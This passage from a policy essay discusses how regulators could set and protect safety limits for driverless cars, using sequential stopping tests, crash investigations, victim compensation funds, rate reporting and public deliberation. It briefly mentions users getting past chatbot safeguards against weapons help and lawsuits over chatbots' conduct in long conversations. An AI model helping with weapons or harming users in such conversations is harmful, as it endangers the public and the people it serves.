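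The regulator also has to stick to the distance. Betschinske and colleagues describe the problem of optional stopping, where testers who have not got the result they wanted simply extend the test. One solution is a sequential test devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, which allows officials to check the record continuously. If they want to tell a fleet no safer than human drivers from one five times as safe, with about a 5% chance of either mistake, the test works out as follows:

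- The fleet may grow after 18 million miles without a serious crash. Each crash adds 10 million miles to that distance.
- The fleet must pause if its second serious crash comes within 1.7 million miles, its third within 12 million or its fourth within 22 million.

A single crash never triggers a pause under this test, however much attention the victim gets. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have a roughly even chance of either result, so a regulator who considers that safe enough should choose a looser pair of rates.

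The main weakness is that the cars keep changing. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that models of this kind often assume a constant failure rate, which a software update or new surroundings can change. A company that may restart the count after every update can erase a bad record by making a trivial update, but if old miles count forever, they can hide the effect of a dangerous update. A limit of 25 million miles helps with both problems, since a fleet of Waymo's size drives that far in about two months.

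Counting disasters would be useless for the most capable general models, because the first disaster could kill a million people. Regulators would have to count near misses instead, such as cases where users get past a model's safeguards against helping with weapons.

### Repairing the fault without changing the limit

A count of crashes doesn't show whether a crash was bad luck or the first sign of a defect that every car shares, so somebody has to investigate each serious case. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why an aircraft crashed and recommends changes, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the rules. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's finding about the probable cause as evidence in a claim for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight the investigation.

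Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. US regulators grounded the model for 20 months, until Boeing changed the software that had pushed both planes' noses down. But they kept the general standard of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Regulators responded similarly to the airbags that killed children. Slotkin recounts that they let manufacturers reduce the airbags' force, and that the new designs had reached most cars by 1998.

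The main weakness of this approach, which the 737 MAX also shows, is that investigations are slow. The second plane crashed more than four months after the first, before investigators had finished their work. The NTSB took 20 months to determine the probable cause of Elaine Herzberg's death. Someone must therefore have the power to stop the vehicles in the meantime, and will have to use it when public attention is greatest.

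Investigators also depend on what companies tell them. According to Slotkin, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and three years of federal oversight for omitting the dragging of a pedestrian from a crash report.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. There are no equivalent inspectors for chatbots, so families' lawyers have done much of the investigating.

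### Paying the victims

A death can create pressure for a stricter limit partly because the family has no other way to get justice. A separate compensation scheme could meet their claim directly. The usual model is the US vaccine injury program, which Congress created in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits would drive manufacturers out of the market. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) explains how it works:

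1. A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays into a fund.
2. An injured person files a claim against the government instead of suing the manufacturer.
3. If the injury is on an official list and began within the listed time, the person does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it. Otherwise they must show that it probably did.
4. A court officer called a special master decides the claim. The award for a death is $250,000.
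5. The claimant can accept the award and give up the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject it and go to court.

Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong. HRSA, the health agency that helps run the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the program has paid out about $5.6 billion since 1988 and compensated 13,310 of the 26,670 claims decided. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

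The program is slower than its designers hoped. A claim takes two to three years, the law allows only eight special masters, and more than 3,400 claims were waiting in September 2025. It is also open to political pressure, because the health secretary can change the list of injuries. Officials added shoulder injuries in 2017, issued a rule in January 2021 to remove them, and then withdrew that rule. In October 2026 the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, began a new push on vaccine injuries (Aboulenein, *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*).

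A badly designed fund can leave victims with almost nothing. People injured by Covid-19 vaccines, including those who developed clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, have to use a different program. By June 2026 it had decided 8,004 claims and paid 90, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, blames features of the program such as a one-year deadline and a very high standard of proof. Some claimants never sent the required medical records, so these figures don't show how many deserving people the program turned away.

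*Navigating the future* (Totaro and Raso, 2025) proposes a federal fund for people hurt by driverless cars. Companies that take part would have to share safety data, and might contribute according to the miles their cars drive. If the fleet in the billion-mile example paid $14.2 million for each of its 2.4 expected deaths, the cost would be about 3.4 cents a mile, or 17 cents for a five-mile ride. At the vaccine program's $250,000 per death, the cost would be 0.06 cents a mile, which would give a company very little reason to make its cars safer.

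Totaro and Raso leave open whether a careless company could use the fund. Charging every company the same amount per mile would make careful companies pay for dangerous ones, so the charge should depend on each company's own record. A fund could also hide useful evidence. The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine drew attention to how chatbots behaved in long conversations, and private payments might not have.

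Two papers propose similar schemes for other kinds of AI. Sie wants one for patients, who may be unable to show that any doctor or company breached a duty (*Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*). Tran wants governments to help pay for harm in "regulatory sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision with some rules relaxed (*Who Foots the Bill?*). She argues that a government that designs and supervises such a test shares responsibility for the risk. She also separates compensation from deterrence, since regulators can punish carelessness even if someone other than the careless party compensates the victim.

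The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, favors the opposite approach for catastrophes, such as those that kill 100 people or more. It wants developers of the most powerful systems to pay whether or not they were careless. That would give them a strong reason to prevent such harm, but only up to the amount that would bankrupt them. At $14.2 million each, a million deaths would cost $14.2 trillion, more than any company could pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) looks beyond vaccines to arrangements for nuclear accidents and financial crises. American nuclear operators, for example, must all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than its insurance covers, so each has a reason to care how safely the others operate.

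It is uncertain whether paying victims would reduce the pressure for stricter limits. The closest evidence comes from the University of Michigan's hospitals, which in 2001 began admitting their errors, explaining them and offering compensation. Slotkin cites a 2010 study that found fewer claims and lawsuits afterwards. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so something else may have contributed to the drop. It also did not measure how much risk patients would accept. Victims deserve compensation even if it has no effect on public opinion.

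### Crashes without miles

American robotaxi companies must report their crashes to the federal government, but they don't have to report how many miles their cars drove or where. Slotkin calls the result "a numerator with no denominator". He wants every company to publish crash rates by mile and location, and regulators to check them against police and insurance records. A group of doctors asked for similar federal reporting rules in a letter that Axios covered in *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026).

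Vaccine data show how much the denominator matters. Between 2006 and 2024, claims for flu vaccines led to 8,289 awards and claims for plain tetanus vaccines led to 139. But manufacturers distributed 2.7 billion doses of flu vaccine and under 4 million of the tetanus vaccine. There were therefore about 3 awards per million doses for flu and 36 for tetanus, a rate 12 times as high. People can get the rate wrong even with good data. HRSA says there was approximately one award per million doses overall, but its own totals give nearly two.

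A count of deaths involving Waymo's driverless cars would be just as misleading. Slotkin describes two. In one, a person driving at about 98 mph set off a seven-car crash that killed someone in another vehicle. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a hit-and-run driver then killed him. A useful report would say that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in over 220 million miles, that neither was their fault, and that human drivers would have been in about five over the same distance. It should add that chance could explain the difference. In *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, Defant (2026) calls the human driver "the control group", and every report on a crash could include that comparison.

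Officials should also announce beforehand which numbers they will use to judge the results. After New York began redesigning its junctions in 2014, total crashes and injuries rose in the first years while deaths fell, so opponents and supporters could both have cited figures in their favour.

Publishing rates takes little effort, and regulators need them for any stopping rule. But the earlier experiments in which statistics reduced sympathy for a single child were about donations, and Slotkin himself doubts that data will end people's fears.

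### Judging the options side by side

A figure such as 2.4 deaths per billion miles is hard to judge alone, but it is clearly low next to 12. Officials or a panel of citizens could therefore compare complete policies before the cars are on the road. For the billion-mile example, they might see this:

| Policy | Deaths caused by the fleet | Deaths caused by human drivers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
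| Ban the fleet | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Let it drive half the miles | 1.2 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Let it drive all the miles | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

Someone who saw only the fleet's deaths would choose the ban, which has the highest total.

Psychologists call this joint evaluation. In separate evaluation, people see one option at a time. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations*, compared the two using real contributions. People who saw only one appeal gave more to a single identified victim than to an identified group, but those who had to choose between the two preferred the group. Later researchers have struggled to reproduce the advantage of the single victim, so the reversal may be smaller than it looked. Still, if people favor the larger group when they see both, joint evaluation is a sensible precaution.

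Setting a threshold before the victims are known doesn't make everyone choose to save the larger number. In *The influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making*, 1,232 people in Sweden and the United States could leave a potentially life-saving vaccine with one child or give it to five others. About a third left it with the one child. Helping the five meant taking the vaccine away from that child, so many of them were probably unwilling to take it away rather than indifferent to the five. People may be similarly unwilling to approve a self-driving car that will kill someone who would otherwise have lived.

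Whoever draws up the table also has a lot of power over the answer, which could change if they added lower speed limits as a fourth policy or a column for deaths among wheelchair users. A panel may also change its mind when it meets a real victim, as people did in the discussions of costly medical treatments. The panel should probably hear about likely victims, including victims of human drivers, before it decides, so that the first real case doesn't come as a surprise.

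### Should the people saved have faces too?

Slotkin's *Don't Fear Self-Driving Cars. They Save Lives* begins with a teenager who was thrown from a car in an ordinary crash and was beyond help by the time surgeons operated. Slotkin can't know that a driverless car would have saved the boy, but his death is the kind that such cars could prevent. Campaigners could also describe people whose benefit is easier to identify, such as someone with a disability who can travel alone for the first time.

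Some evidence suggests this could work. In the vaccine experiments, people were fairly consistently more willing to give the vaccine to the group of five when its members were identified. But identifying the single child sometimes backfired, which *Influence of identifiability and singularity in moral decision making* attributes to emotional reactance, roughly the resentment people feel when they think someone is pressuring them. A story about the people saved could backfire in the same way. Schneier, for instance, wrote that Slotkin's essay "honestly sounds like it was paid for by Waymo".

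An obvious objection is that this answers one bias with another. A moving story about a car crash contains no more information about the safety of robotaxis than a moving story about a robotaxi's victim. If stories decided the matter, the outcome would depend on publicity, and robotaxi companies can afford very good publicists.

Stories are easier to defend when they correct an imbalance in what people already hear. In the billion-mile example, human drivers cause five times as many deaths as the fleet, so a newspaper that treated every victim equally would run five stories about ordinary crashes for each one about the fleet. An official who tells one of these stories should also give the death rates and say that nobody can know who would have been saved. Since identifying a victim seems to have little effect on average, stories will probably do less good or harm than their supporters and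 critics expect.

### Being safe and feeling safe

Slotkin's main argument in 2026 was that making a machine safe and making it feel safe are different jobs. He takes the idea from medicine. Thomas Lee, a doctor who studies patients' experiences, told him about a woman whose knee operation went perfectly but who moved to another practice after hearing two nurses argue outside her room. She had no way to assess the surgery, so she relied on what she overheard. Slotkin thinks the stalled Waymos in San Francisco's power cut had the same effect, although the company reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions where the traffic lights were out.

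He felt this himself a few weeks later, when his Waymo stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there after the light turned green. He had just argued in *The New York Times* that the cars were saving lives, but he still found it hard not to feel that this one was broken.

American hospitals have had to publish standardized surveys of patients' experiences since 2008, and by 2012 Medicare had tied some of their payments to the results. Slotkin wants robotaxi companies to measure how safe people feel as carefully as they count crashes. In the surveys described earlier, trust explained more of the risk people would accept than fear did, which supports part of his case. A car that explained why it had stopped might keep passengers' trust even if the crash rate didn't change.

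A company could also make an unsafe car feel safe with calm voices and smooth braking, which don't prevent collisions. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety science, told Slotkin that the trouble with incidents like the power cut "isn't a performance problem; it's an interpretation problem". That may be fair for the power cut, but Waymo's cars later drove into closed freeway construction zones, and anyone who felt unsafe about that was right. Regulators should therefore keep surveys of public feeling separate from the evidence they use to set a limit. They should also investigate when feelings suddenly get worse, in case people have noticed something that isn't in the crash figures.

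### Who should decide?

All these procedures give officials some protection from public anger, which needs justification in a democracy. People who want a stricter limit may care about things that a count of deaths leaves out, such as who bears the risk, who profits from it and whether anyone will answer for a mistake. Even engineers' definitions leave room for these concerns. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) quotes a road-vehicle standard that defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". Expertise in measuring crash rates gives engineers no special authority on which moral concepts are valid.

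In the letter reported by Axios, the doctors ask states and cities to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with evidence-based rules. They cite efforts to block robotaxis in New York, Massachusetts, Washington State, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. But some opponents drive for a living, and crash data can't show that they are wrong to worry about their jobs. Slotkin, who supports the cars, accepts that this fear "isn't a misperception". If a state bans robotaxis to protect drivers' jobs, its residents should know roughly how many more people may die as a result, but they can understand the number and still disagree with the doctors.

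The evidence on identified victims strengthens the democratic objection. People demand safer machines even in surveys that mention no victim, so officials can't dismiss the demand as an overreaction to named victims. They might be entitled to discount it if that were its only cause.

Ignoring the public can also fail in practice. In 1974 American regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting unless the people in front had fastened their seat belts. It worked, but a heavy bag of groceries on the seat could trigger it, and drivers hated it. Congress outlawed it within a year.

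There is still a good argument for protecting a limit once it exists. The people a fleet will save can't organize, because they don't know they will be among those saved, whereas a victim's family and the company can both lobby. A limit that changes after every notorious crash also reflects the views of whoever is paying attention that week, who might choose differently if they compared the alternatives.

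The fairest arrangement is probably for elected politicians to set the limit in public, with advice from a citizens' panel, and for experts to apply it. The law could require a regular review of the limit, perhaps every two years. Between reviews, a crash could lead to a pause, a repair or compensation, but before voting to change the limit, politicians would have to publish the expected deaths under both the old and new limits. They could still choose the stricter one.
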